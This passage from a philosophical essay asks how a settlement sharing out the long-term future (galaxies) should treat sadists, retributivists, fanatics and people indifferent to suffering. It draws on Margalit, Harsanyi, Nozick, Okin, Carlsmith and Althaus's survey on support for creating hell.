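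Margalit's best-known example is the Munich Agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia with a large German population. In Margalit's view, the agreement was rotten because the other signatory was Hitler, whose movement rejected the idea of a shared humanity, and not because of its terms. He asks us to imagine the same demand from Walther Rathenau, a respected statesman of the Weimar Republic, made in the name of self-determination for the three million Sudeten Germans. That argument would have been flawed but moral. Margalit also doesn't fault Neville Chamberlain's motive, which was a sincere wish for peace, and he considers trusting a man who habitually broke his promises a blunder rather than a sin.

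If Margalit is right about Munich, the parties to a settlement should refuse to deal with a movement like Nazism even when its demands are harmless. That conclusion doesn't obviously extend to sadists, who may enjoy a victim's pain without any doctrine about who is human. The terms of the Munich agreement may also have been worse than he allows. When he discussed his book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009) at the Carnegie Council, a member of the audience suggested that the agreement was rotten because the parties bargained with Czechoslovakia's territory while keeping the Czechoslovaks out of the talks. Margalit agreed that a third party usually suffers from a rotten compromise. A deal that gave sadists a galaxy would fit this pattern, because the victims would suffer from it and have no part in the negotiations.

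The American Constitution's compromise on slavery is closer to that case, since the objection is to its terms, not its signatories, whom Margalit calls exceptionally impressive. To hold the Union together, the framers let the import of slaves continue until 1808 and required free states to return people who had escaped. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called the result "a covenant with death". Margalit was less sure in his lectures, because the Constitution had not created slavery and he thought the Union had probably done more to undermine it than to maintain it. He decided that the verdict depended on what the framers could believe in good faith at the time, and on how long the enslaved would have to wait for freedom.

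Margalit set the limit at one generation. In the Bible, the generation that left Egypt with Moses died in the desert so that its children could enter the Promised Land. Margalit thinks people may choose to make such a sacrifice for their children, but nobody may impose it on them. James Madison thought it dishonourable to delay a ban on the slave trade for twenty years, but he defended the delay because the previous arrangement had allowed the trade forever. Margalit does not think that improvement is enough. By 2009 he was firmer, and compared slavery to a cockroach in the soup, which ruins all of it, rather than a fly in the ointment, which spoils it a little. He said he could have seen a very strong case for the Union if the framers had promised to abolish slavery by 1808.

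A permanent grant of resources to sadists would fail this test because no generation of victims could expect to see it end.

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson think the limit of one generation is arbitrary. In *Cockroaches and Compromise*, a review of their book and Margalit's, Paul Starr reports that they generally favour any compromise that improves on the status quo, unless it would prevent a better one later. Starr grants that the limit is somewhat arbitrary but sees a use for firm prohibitions. He argues that a statesman who has taken in Margalit's warning should tremble before signing an agreement that lets an inhuman regime continue, whereas Gutmann and Thompson's test would not make him feel that anything is forbidden. A reviewer in *Commonweal* also found Margalit's absolute ban less convincing than the rest of his account of compromise.

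At the end of his first lecture, Margalit admits that telling people to avoid rotten compromises "come what may" was an overstatement. He allows such a compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. Suppose sadists already control ten galaxies and offer to free nine if the other parties recognise their claim to the tenth. Margalit and his critics could both accept this offer. If the sadists offered to free only one galaxy, his critics could still accept because that improves on the status quo, but Margalit would have to refuse because the cruelty prevented is hardly much worse than the cruelty that remains.

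### Responsibility for what others do with their share

Starr's review describes another of Margalit's cases. At the Yalta conference, towards the end of the Second World War, Churchill and Roosevelt tacitly agreed to send Soviet prisoners of war and refugees home by force. The operation covered about two million people and lasted until 1947. It was code-named Keelhaul, after a naval punishment that few victims survived, which strongly suggests that British and American officials knew what Stalin intended. The officials did not carry out the punishment, but Stalin needed their help to get hold of the prisoners.

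Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for humanitarian organisations, and Robert Goodin analyse such help in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They hold that a person becomes complicit by knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong. He need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, though he is more to blame if he does. His blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely he acted, how much he knew and how much his contribution mattered.

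On this account, parties who assign an unclaimed galaxy to people who have announced that they will fill it with torture are complicit in the torture. They know the plan, nobody has forced them to agree, and the sadists could not torture on that scale without the galaxy. Wanting only peace, or only what the sadists gave in return, does not excuse them. Parties who merely failed to take away a galaxy the sadists already held would not be complicit in this way.

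Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity is always a reason against an action, but that stronger reasons sometimes outweigh it. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Aid organisations were feeding hundreds of thousands of people there, but the men who had organised the genocide controlled the camps and diverted supplies to their own forces. Some organisations withdrew, and others stayed because the refugees would have suffered without them. The parties to a settlement could rarely appeal to reasons like these, because setting aside a galaxy for torture would not usually help anyone in need. They could do so if the grant prevented a war, but they would then be relying on much the same exception as Margalit.

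The case of the camps also shows a practical weakness in Harsanyi's approach. The aid workers did not intend to feed an army, but the army's leaders could take the food. Likewise, a sadist who receives resources for his music and garden could use them to build a torture chamber. Ignoring his cruelty when calculating his share protects nobody unless the parties also check how he uses it.

### Objections to excluding malice

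Harsanyi's theory counts preferences because he thinks a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them. Critics can fairly ask why he stops counting them when he dislikes the result. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected to a milder adjustment, in which Harsanyi sets aside choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath thought this alone made the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty.

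Harsanyi excluded more than malice. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), he describes Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for an ineffective drug because he thinks it is the best treatment. Harsanyi would go by what Ron would want if he knew the medical facts. He also disregards the apparent preferences of people who wash their hands compulsively, or who have persuaded themselves that they like whatever is fashionable. But these cases don't fully answer the charge, because Harsanyi corrects Ron's preference for Ron's own sake, using something else that Ron wants, whereas he ignores the sadist's preference for the victim's sake.

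Harsanyi has a better answer in his account of why preferences count. If we count people's preferences because we feel goodwill towards them, we have no reason to count their ill will. This makes the theory consistent but, as Harsanyi accepts, it won't persuade anyone who lacks that goodwill. He thinks rational argument can show people what to do if they want to serve common human interests, but cannot show that they must want to. Excluding ill will is therefore a moral commitment that the other parties bring to the negotiations, much as Estlund thought political liberals had to maintain that their own test was true.

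Critics may also say that a sadist's desire is as real and as strong as anyone's. Harsanyi himself thought that stronger desires deserve higher priority, other things being equal, and he measured their strength by the risks people take to satisfy them. If a man pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000, winning must matter to him at least a thousand times as much as losing $5, although the prize is only two hundred times the price. His other example is a person who risks his life to escape a despotic government and go to university. By the same measure, a sadist who risks decades in prison to hurt a stranger has a very strong desire to do it.

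The risk a sadist would take to get a victim shows how much he wants one, but Harsanyi's point is that nobody owes him help, however strong the desire. If such desires are excluded, someone whose life revolves around cruelty would lose almost everything he values, while a person with an occasional spiteful impulse would hardly notice the rule. A defender of the exclusion has to accept this inequality and say that it is better for the sadist to lose out than for the people he would hurt to suffer.

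People may also call their opponents cruel to exclude them. Margalit knows that politicians have abused his favourite example. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis of 1956, called the Egyptian president Nasser "Mussolini on the Nile". A narrow definition of cruelty offers some protection, because an accuser would have to show that a group wants others to suffer, not merely that its way of life offends people.

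The hardest objection is that refusing a deal may cause more cruelty than accepting it. Suppose the sadists would settle for one galaxy out of a hundred, but without a deal would start a war that they have a 10% chance of winning, and would fill all hundred with torture if they won. Refusing then leads to ten galaxies of torture on average, compared with one under the deal, so someone who cares about the victims has a strong reason to sign. Margalit's exception seems to allow this, and when asked about regimes with nuclear weapons, he said his answer might be yes if the other side was using coercion. But the reason to sign is then the threat rather than the sadists' wish, and they would get nothing if they were weak or peaceful.

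### Retribution, domination and indifference

Harsanyi conceded that he had no satisfactory general theory of which interests are legitimate, and the case of retributivists shows why he needed one. He lists resentment among the preferences to exclude, but a retributivist who wants certain people to suffer without end will say that he wants justice and bears them no malice. He might keep his claim to a share if he is judged by his motive, so parties who want to exclude him need a rule about aims. They then have to decide whether that rule also covers ordinary punishment, which is meant to be unpleasant too. They could allow punishment that protects people or has a fixed limit, and give no weight to a wish for suffering beyond that.

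Margalit's idea of humiliation covers the domination of contented subjects better than a rule against cruelty does, because a person can be happy while his master treats him as a tool. But Margalit bases morality on membership of the human species, so his account gives little basis for judging a master who rules contented digital minds.

Indifference escapes Harsanyi's exclusion for a different reason. Suppose that 1,001 people want cheap meat, that each gains 1 unit from eating it, and that producing it causes an animal 1,000 units of suffering. These are the same numbers as in the torture example, so the total is again +1, even if the animal's suffering counts in full. The exclusion changes nothing here, because the diners have an ordinary preference for cheap meat and nobody wants the animal to suffer. Their fault is that they care too little about how the meat is produced, and the parties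 cannot correct a missing concern by excluding a preference.

The argument from complicity applies more widely, because it depends on what the parties know, not on what the recipients want. If the parties knowingly give a galaxy to people who will cover it with factory farms, they contribute to the suffering as surely as if they had given it to sadists. But a refusal that broad would exclude most people alive today.

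## Sharing with the holders while restricting what they may do

The parties could give every group a share of the long-term future but forbid certain uses of it. A sadist, for example, would hold a galaxy on the same terms as everyone else, including a ban on torturing anyone there.

People who favour this arrangement disagree about how much to forbid. The most permissive versions come from libertarian political philosophy and would let a community live by almost any rules as long as its members can leave.

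### Communities that people can leave

The American philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with what he called a framework for utopia. He doubted that one kind of society could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor, so he looked for an arrangement that would let each find a suitable community.

Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you imagine and live in it, but everyone in it has the same power, so anyone who would prefer another world can create one and move there. If you create a world where you rule as emperor and exploit everybody, your subjects will leave for a similar world without you. Only worlds that nobody wants to leave will last. Nozick thinks the nearest real equivalent is a society with a great variety of communities and a central authority that stops them from attacking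 one another and protects each person's right to leave. Inside a community, the rules may be as strict as its members will accept. He even believed that a free system would let a man sell himself into slavery.

A sadist in such a society would have to find volunteers.

Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, defends a similar arrangement in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), which pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People may live together on whatever terms their consciences accept, and may leave when they no longer accept them. He argues that the wider society need not make leaving easy, because what a person would lose by leaving affects her decision but not her freedom to make it. In an earlier essay, *Cultural Toleration* (1997), he acknowledged that under such toleration some communities might leave children unschooled, deny them conventional medical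 care or inflict cruel punishments.

The philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1998) notes in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* that Kukathas opposes special protections and subsidies for groups that treat their own members illiberally. By his argument, therefore, such a community could keep the land it has, but no one would be obliged to give it a new galaxy.

### When nobody can really leave

Okin's main objection is that a right to leave may be worth very little to someone who grew up knowing nothing else. One of her examples is the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, whose public funding Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal had defended. Boys in its schools learn almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. Okin asks what happens to a boy with no aptitude for religious study who might have been a musician or a mathematician. Girls get a broader education, but it is meant to prepare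 them to support a scholar and raise many children.

Kukathas judges a way of life by whether the people in it are "prepared to acquiesce in it". Okin uses one of his own arguments to challenge this standard. He opposes special rights for illiberal groups partly because the leaders who claim to speak for a group may have different interests from its ordinary members. Okin replies that this is just as true when outsiders leave the group alone. Women may acquiesce because they have no power, or because they have learned almost from birth to think of themselves as inferior. Kukathas thinks a community is entitled to try to live by its customs, but he would let a court annul a forced marriage if the bride asked for it. Okin points out that families have many ways to prevent a daughter from asking.

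In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that members of a group must realistically be able to leave, not just have a formal right to. Girls who get less schooling, marry early and learn to defer to men are less able to leave than their brothers, though they often have more reason to. Many women also don't want to leave. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) describes how a woman who goes may have to "leave her whole world behind", but adds that women and girls rarely benefit when the state jails their relatives instead.

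The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, took Okin to mean that minorities should treat men and women equally before they receive any group rights. He called this impractical and dangerous, partly because nobody can measure inequality between men and women beyond a certain point. Parties who granted each galaxy only on condition of equal treatment inside it would have the same trouble measuring compliance. They could more easily agree to forbid a few extreme abuses.

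Beings whom a community creates for its own purposes are in a worse position than Okin's schoolgirls. They never agreed to join, and their makers can decide what they know and want. Nozick saw a version of this problem. In his thought experiment, you may not stipulate that the inhabitants of the world you imagine want to live there more than anywhere else, since that would make their right to leave meaningless. He also thought children must somehow learn about alternatives to the community they were born in, and admitted that some communities would want to prevent this.

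A right of exit can't be the only protection for newly created minds, because a dominator could create a mind that would never wish to leave. Even a digital mind that wanted to leave would need someone to move it to another computer. The value of a right of exit also depends partly on the society a person would enter (Kukathas 2013, *Exit, freedom and gender*, summary), and a newly created mind may have no society waiting for it. It might also suffer terribly in the first second of its life, before it could ask to leave. The parties therefore also need rules about what anyone may do to such minds.

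### A founding law against extreme suffering

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes a founding charter, an "intergalactic constitution", that would bind every territory. Without one, if each group is sovereign in its own territory, fanatics can do as they like there. If everyone votes on everything instead, fanatics will probably lose most votes, but they can still trade their support for harmful concessions. Althaus and his co-authors think the charter's most important provision may well be a universal law against "deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering upon any sentient being". They see this as an extension of existing human rights law, which is also universal in principle and badly enforced.

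The words "any sentient being" extend the law to victims whom Forst's reciprocity and Rawls's theory of justice leave out, such as animals.

A footnote in the essay adds that fanatics should get equal protection. If the law stops fanatics from creating what others consider extremely bad, it should also stop others from doing what fanatics consider extremely bad, such as gratuitously burning holy books, unless there are very strong reasons to allow it. This might persuade more groups to sign, but it could undo the settlement. If a strong objection is enough to earn protection, the least tolerant groups will be able to forbid the most. The essay itself describes religious groups that condemn music and most books, and warns that fanatics might regard very happy digital minds as abominations.

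### What happens in someone else's backyard

Carlsmith offers a way to avoid this in his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips and would kill everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith thinks decent people differ from Clippy in more than wanting better things than paperclips, because they also give some weight to what others want just because others want it. A decent person who woke up among aliens with strange values would not kill them, even if he could get away with it and had better plans for their planet.

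Carlsmith can give other people's wishes this weight without returning to the pure preference utilitarianism he rejects, because he uses boundaries to mark out what is each person's own business, rather than simply adding up everyone's wishes. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose one peculiarity is spending their money on paperclips, which they stack in their backyards. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but it isn't their concern. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what others do in their own space a "meddling preference".

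A boundary doesn't protect everything that happens inside it. Parents may not torture their children at home, and Carlsmith thinks the same will apply to digital minds once people can make them suffer on a personal computer. He would tolerate peaceful paperclip-makers but not sadists who want to use their backyards as torture chambers, or people who demand to own suffering slaves. Usually this is because the owner has violated somebody else's boundary inside his own. The parties can therefore forbid torture in a distant galaxy without also forbidding music there to satisfy a fanatic who hates it. The tortured mind has a claim of its own, whereas the fanatic is objecting to what other people do with their own lives.

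Carlsmith doesn't claim that this line is neutral, and he says that drawing it takes work and probably some specifically human values. He accepts that respect for boundaries would permit some very disappointing futures. If the paperclip sect honestly acquired most of the galaxies and left everyone else ample room, he would consider the result a catastrophic waste, but not a justification for the kind of force people may use against an invader. He argues that the more differences in values people treat as grounds for force, the more they are asking either for violence or for everyone to have the same values.

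### A say over what others want for you

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers an ordinary man called Steve, who has no special influence over a powerful AI that takes its goals from billions of people. Cederborg argues that several rules for combining their wishes would give dangerous influence to people who want to hurt others. He also thinks that what the AI wants for Steve matters most to Steve, and that Steve should not rely on restrictions alone, because a clever AI that wanted to hurt him would find ways around them.

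Cederborg therefore proposes that each person should have meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts any preference that refers to them. He gives the example of Dave, who cracks his knuckles and enjoys it. Everyone else would like Dave to stop being the kind of person who enjoys it, and this is the only disagreement. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, which Cederborg's condition would prevent. He considers the condition necessary for safety but not sufficient.

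Cederborg's condition would help the people whom retributivists want to punish, since the wish to punish them refers to them. But a wish to stop Dave from torturing people also refers to Dave, who would presumably use his influence to resist it. Cederborg asks for influence, not a veto, and admits that some cases are unclear. To combine his condition with a ban on torture, the parties would have to give people more control over what happens to them than over rules about what they do to others. They would also need someone to speak for beings who don't exist yet.

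### Drafting the prohibition

Althaus and his co-authors leave the details of their law to future work, and much depends on how the parties define its terms.

The word "extreme" keeps the law from covering every broken heart and prison sentence, but people can evade any threshold by stopping just short of it. Suppose the parties could measure pain on a scale from 0 to 10 and banned anything above 8. A sadist could then keep a billion victims at 7.9 for as long as he liked. The parties could reduce this problem by also counting duration and the number of victims, so that milder pain would break the law if it went on for years, but they would then have to accept a stricter law for everyone.

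Banning only involuntary suffering leaves people free to choose suffering, as marathon runners and hermits do. The same essay on fanaticism describes hypothetical ideologies that regard suffering as purifying and impose it on their own members, perhaps forever. Those members might say they consent. A retributivist community could also claim that its residents accepted eternal punishment when they chose to live there, and Nozick, who would let people sell themselves into slavery, might have had to accept that claim. A sensible rule would count consent only while the person can still withdraw it, so that a zealot who agreed to endless penance could stop at any time. It would also have to disregard the consent of minds designed to give it.

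Read narrowly, a law against "deliberately" causing extreme suffering would not cover suffering that is a by-product. It would leave factory farmers alone, although Althaus and his co-authors call factory farming arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time. It would also give sadists an excuse, because they could describe their torture as medical research. The parties could extend the law to anyone who knowingly causes extreme suffering and has a harmless way to get what they want. This would cover most factory farming once good substitutes were cheap, but it would also make the agreement harder to reach, since far more people would have to change how they live.

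Someone would have to check that the holders obeyed the restrictions. Light from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about 2.5 million years to reach Earth, so an inspector there could not report a crime in time for anyone here to help the victims. The parties would have to send inspectors, or machines that prevent torture, along with the settlers. Inspectors would need access to private computers, where a sadist could hide a great many victims, and that access would attract dominators to the job. The parties might limit the inspectors' powers to detecting and stopping extreme suffering, but they would still have to trust inspectors who were too far away to supervise.

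It would be easier to enforce the law if sadists could get what they want without a victim. Some might be satisfied with willing partners or fiction, but others want the victim to be unwilling. They might accept a simulated victim, such as a game character that only looks as if it is in pain. A detailed simulation of a human brain, however, might really be in pain. The more closely the simulation has to resemble a person to convince the sadist, the greater the risk that it can feel. Carlsmith doubts that current ideas about consciousness are reliable enough to settle such questions and recommends caution. The parties could allow substitutes that are plainly too simple to suffer, and a sadist who rejected them would have to go without.

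### What each group would keep

People who are indifferent to suffering would lose the least. If the law covered suffering caused as a by-product, they would have to give up their cheapest methods, but they never wanted the suffering and could spend the rest of their share as they pleased.

Retributivists could keep their beliefs and imprison criminals for limited terms, but they could not build a hell, and many of them would regard that restriction as a serious loss. If they also resented the happiness of sinners in other galaxies, Carlsmith's account would not protect that resentment, because it concerns what happens in other people's territory.

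The proposed law doesn't protect a dominator's subjects if they are content. A right of exit would free those who came to want something else, and Cederborg's condition would give them some influence over their ruler's plans for them. Neither would help a mind whose maker had removed its capacity to object. The parties could fix this by adapting Nozick's stipulation into a rule that nobody may create a mind that cannot want to leave.

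The hardest case is the sadist who cares about little except hurting real victims. He receives a galaxy but may not do the one thing he wanted it for, so he could fairly say that the others have excluded him while claiming to include him. The parties can answer that he keeps his vote, his safety and whatever he values besides cruelty, and that the prohibition binds his neighbours too. He also does better than he would under Harsanyi's approach. If cruelty made up nine tenths of what he wanted, Harsanyi would base his share on the remaining tenth, whereas here he gets as much as anyone and can trade what he doesn't need. The parties would only have to make sure that he could not trade it for an exemption from the law, because that would harm his victims.

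This answer will not satisfy someone who wants only other people's pain. The restricted share is close to worthless to him, and the parties should admit that. But because they would not have given the galaxy to somebody else, he would still own it if he changed his mind.

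## How common harmful values are and whether reflection would change them

It matters much less which of the five positions the parties to an agreement choose if hardly anyone wants others to suffer, or if most people who do would stop wanting it after thinking it over. Psychologists have some evidence on how common harmful values are, but whether reflection would change them is still mostly a matter of argument.

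### How many people would create a hell

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements about eternal punishment on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell were not real, or came to an end, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that the world should have a system "that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever". The third was that the respondents would create such a system themselves if they could.

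People sometimes agree with a statement like this without meaning much by it, so the researchers counted only respondents who also gave consistent answers to two other questions. To be counted, respondents had to choose "Forever" from a list that began with "Not at all" and "Minutes" when asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain. They also had to answer at least 1% when asked what proportion of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

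| Respondents who agreed and gave both matching answers | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers describe both the UK and China as mostly atheist or agnostic. More than half of all the respondents analysed thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever, so they did not have only a few tyrants in mind.

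These figures come from only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents, or 35%. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an impossible age. They also dropped people whose answers contradicted each other, such as someone who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve endless pain. Stricter rules left 748 people, whose answers were similar but somewhat less retributive.

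Removing careless answers is good practice, but the remaining respondents may differ from those removed. This problem is worst in Pakistan, where only 13% of respondents passed the screening. Of those, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three conditions. So about four in five apparent supporters failed at least one of the other two conditions.

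The combined measure protects the results against random clicking. Someone clicking at random would have a three in seven chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and, if the question about duration had ten options, a one in ten chance of choosing "Forever", so he would pass both tests only about 4% of the time. The measure gives less protection against people who read quickly and treat every question as a chance to condemn evil, as Althaus and his co-authors suspect many did.

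The samples were not representative either. The British and American respondents came from the paid survey website Prolific and the rest from a similar site, Positly, so some of the difference between countries may be due to the difference in websites. Of the Americans on Prolific, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in an American sample from Positly, which was much closer to the national figure.

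The survey asked about a hypothetical hell that respondents didn't have to build, pay for or watch anyone suffer in. The researchers admit that people answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, but they add that a sufficiently powerful AI might make carrying out a wish as easy as filling in a survey. That is a reason to take even casual answers seriously. I still think the survey is good evidence that a noticeable minority will endorse eternal torture when asked, but weak evidence of how many would go through with it.

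### Sadism in ordinary people

The survey also measured sadism, using a short questionnaire with no items about people deserving to suffer. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, wanting to create hell correlated with sadism at 0.25 and with several signs of fanaticism at 0.26 to 0.37. The strongest of these correlations was with the view that society should always follow the respondent's core principles, even if other people disagree. These modest correlations suggest that sadists and fanatics are more likely to want a hell, but many people who want one may be neither.

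Psychologists use the term "everyday sadism" for the enjoyment of cruelty among people who are not criminals or psychiatric patients. In 2013 Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus asked 71 students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping someone else kill them, cleaning toilets or putting a hand in ice water. About 27% chose to kill the bugs, which meant dropping them into what looked like a grinder, though a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. These students had the highest average sadism scores.

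In a second experiment, the same researchers let people blast noise at an opponent who would not retaliate. People with high sadism scores were willing to do a boring task first to get the chance. A year later, Buckels, Paulhus and Paul Trapnell surveyed people about commenting online, and 5.6% said they most enjoyed trolling, meaning upsetting other users for fun. People who enjoyed trolling also tended to have higher sadism scores.

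Neither 27% nor 5.6% is the proportion of sadists in the population. Some students may have killed bugs to avoid the tasks involving toilets or cold water, and a troll who enjoys making strangers angry might be horrified by torture. Sadism questionnaires measure degrees of sadism, so the number of people counted as sadists depends on where a researcher sets the cut-off. The experiments do show that some ordinary people will make a small effort to hurt someone who has done nothing to them, but not that these people would want to use a galaxy's resources to hurt others.

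Fanatics are just as hard to count. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that there are 500 million to a billion, or roughly 6–12% of humanity, but they call this a rough approximation. They mainly counted people who support violence for a cause, and some of the surveys they used are more than a decade old. Their estimate for violent ethnic nationalists alone ranges from 50 to 400 million. Someone who would kill for his nation may not want to make anyone suffer forever, so the overall estimate does not measure how many people hold the harmful values discussed here.

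### What people accept for cheap meat

The evidence for indifference is people's everyday behavior. Humans slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought, and most farmed chickens live in crowded industrial sheds. In a 2023 Gallup poll, about 5% of Americans called themselves vegetarian or vegan. Many of the rest know little about farming, and some buy from farms that treat animals well, but most pay for a system they have at least heard is cruel.

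People express more concern for animals in surveys and votes than in what they buy. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 49% of US adults supported a ban on factory farming. The following year, about 63% of California's voters approved a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. Many of those voters must have been buying such products. They seem to care enough about animals to vote for a rule that binds everyone, but not enough to change what they buy while others don't.

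In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus gives a similar explanation. He thinks most people place some value on animals' welfare, though less than on the benefits of eating meat, and hopes that technology will make kindness easier. A commenter replied that technology can also make cruelty more tempting, as it did with factory farming. For example, the best way to control AI systems might turn out to be giving them painful experiences. Althaus agreed that there is no strong reason to expect technology to improve people's morals.

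Weak concern is therefore far more common than any wish to hurt. People also act both better and worse than their stated values suggest. Many who endorse eternal torture in the survey about hell would probably never inflict it, while many who say they oppose cruelty to animals still pay for it.

### The case that cruelty would fade

Habryka (2026), who runs the web forum LessWrong, makes the optimistic case in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want under better conditions, and Habryka applies the idea behind it to a single person. He thinks that if Putin had everything he wanted, feared no rivals, could learn any fact and could make himself wiser, he would probably want a world full of flourishing people.

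Dictators crush rivals and buy off cronies because they would lose power if they didn't, so their conduct is poor evidence of what they would do if nobody could overthrow them. Habryka also thinks the struggle for power selects mainly for competence, not malice. Putin has friends, presumably loves some people and shares most of the ordinary human sense of beauty. Habryka expects good results from humans because of what they already have in common, and doesn't claim that every intelligent mind arrives at the same morality.

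He expects efficient production not to cause suffering as a side effect, because the ideal animal for producing meat would be a mass of muscle and fat with no mind. Anyone with even a tiny concern for suffering could avoid any that remained. He thinks suffering inflicted for revenge would be limited too. A ruler who hated a man called Bob might torture him forever, but would have little reason to create trillions of copies of him to torture, so most of the universe could still be good.

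This claim is about the total, and it is compatible with Bob being tortured forever. One commenter would prefer no future at all to a new paradise in which a single person was tortured for as long as physically possible. Even people who disagree might want an agreement that protects Bob. Habryka is also comparing Putin's values with an empty universe or one run by an inhuman AI, whereas parties deciding whether to give someone a share have better alternatives.

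Thane Ruthenis replied that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others, not just being respected or admired, and might want a group of victims whose suffering was "the whole point". Another commenter thought that a true sadist would find as much beauty and variety in cruelty as other people find in art, and so would not be satisfied with a few victims. Habryka conceded that such a person would be a much harder case, but thought they were very rare. He guessed that there was about a 3% chance that Putin is one.

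Someone else suggested that a sadist really wants the pleasant feeling he gets from power, since he would probably stop if it began to make him feel awful. If so, he could have the feeling without a victim. Someone replied that the same could be said of any desire, and that most people would not accept a pleasant feeling in place of what they want. The sadist may well differ from a parent who looks after a child even when the work is miserable, but nobody in the discussion had evidence that he does.

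People who hate may also reflect in ways that preserve their hatred. A commenter imagined a man who hates Bob so much that no amount of pain seems enough. The man would realise that Bob would suffer less if he let go of his hatred, so he would choose a way of reflecting that keeps it. Habryka answered that this sounds like a destructive habit that few people would endorse on reflection. The commenter agreed that some would be glad to be rid of it, but expected others to hold on to it.

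The same commenter pointed out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal once nobody could check them. This counts against the theory that rulers are cruel out of necessity, but not decisively, because Stalin still feared plots, whereas the Putin in Habryka's hypothetical would have nothing to fear.

### What a fanatic would want on reflection

Althaus and his co-authors think idealisation would fail with many fanatics. Yudkowsky relied partly on people's wish to be better, but a fanatic may wish he were more devout and had fewer doubts. He may also deny that learning more should change his beliefs, because he thinks God or the Party has already told him the truth.

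Some fanatics would rather make the world fit their beliefs than revise those beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently did so in part to make predictions in the Torah come true. The essay describes an imaginary theocratic leader in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his happiness might spare him this and rearrange the world to fit his beliefs.

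In Yudkowsky's example, the al-Qaeda programmers are humble enough to include the whole world because they are careful enough to build the machine themselves. The essay replies that fanatics could steal a machine built by more careful people, just as the Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons without becoming more humble.

Habryka doubts that many people would go on believing important falsehoods if they knew everything there was to know, because true beliefs are so useful. That is probably right about beliefs people act on every day, but a false belief about hell does a believer very little harm and may win him friends. The evidence on how much people value truth is mixed. Althaus and his co-authors cite research in which about 20% of people in Western countries leaned against the view that beliefs should respond to evidence. In the World Values Survey, more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed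 that religion is always right when it conflicts with science.

A wish for punishment can also outlast the belief that produced it. A commenter on Habryka's essay suggested that someone might first want sinners in hell because God wants them there, then come to see their punishment as part of any just world. He would then still want them in hell if he stopped believing in God. A person can also keep the wish to punish without endorsing it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who takes a compassionate view of human behaviour, describes a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler that has survived a lifetime of study, but he insists that he would never want to act on it.

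### Who defines the idealisation

Suppose Paul wants sinners tortured forever because he thinks God commands it, and he also wishes his faith were stronger. Assume that God commands no such thing. If the people running the reflection procedure first tell Paul the facts, he may stop wanting sinners tortured. If they first make him as faithful as he wants to be, he may treat those facts as a temptation and still want the torture. Both procedures use his own preferences and the same information, but the order those people choose can change the result.

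In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list other choices of this kind. Someone has to decide how much weight to give a person's first intuitions relative to simple theories, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the person may move from his starting views. A fanatic who decides these things for himself can choose a procedure that never threatens his creed, but if somebody else decides, the result partly reflects that other person's values.

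Althaus and his co-authors suggest designing a procedure that makes people learn from evidence impartially. They think some fanatics might agree to it, on the argument that if they are right, more knowledge can only prove it. They admit, though, that fanatics are good at explaining away contrary evidence. A fanatic could also object that the procedure tells him what a more open-minded person would want. The parties might reasonably insist on the procedure anyway, but they would be imposing a condition on him, much as Rawls did by requiring people to accept the burdens of judgement.

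One of Habryka's critics argued that it makes little sense to ask whether Putin's extrapolated values would be good until someone defines the extrapolation procedure precisely, and that a badly designed procedure might drive people mad. Habryka replied that this would be no reason to expect worse results from Putin than from anyone else. That is a fair defence of Putin, but it gives others no assurance that the procedure would remove cruelty from anyone's values.

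### Why people may not converge or follow their own reflection

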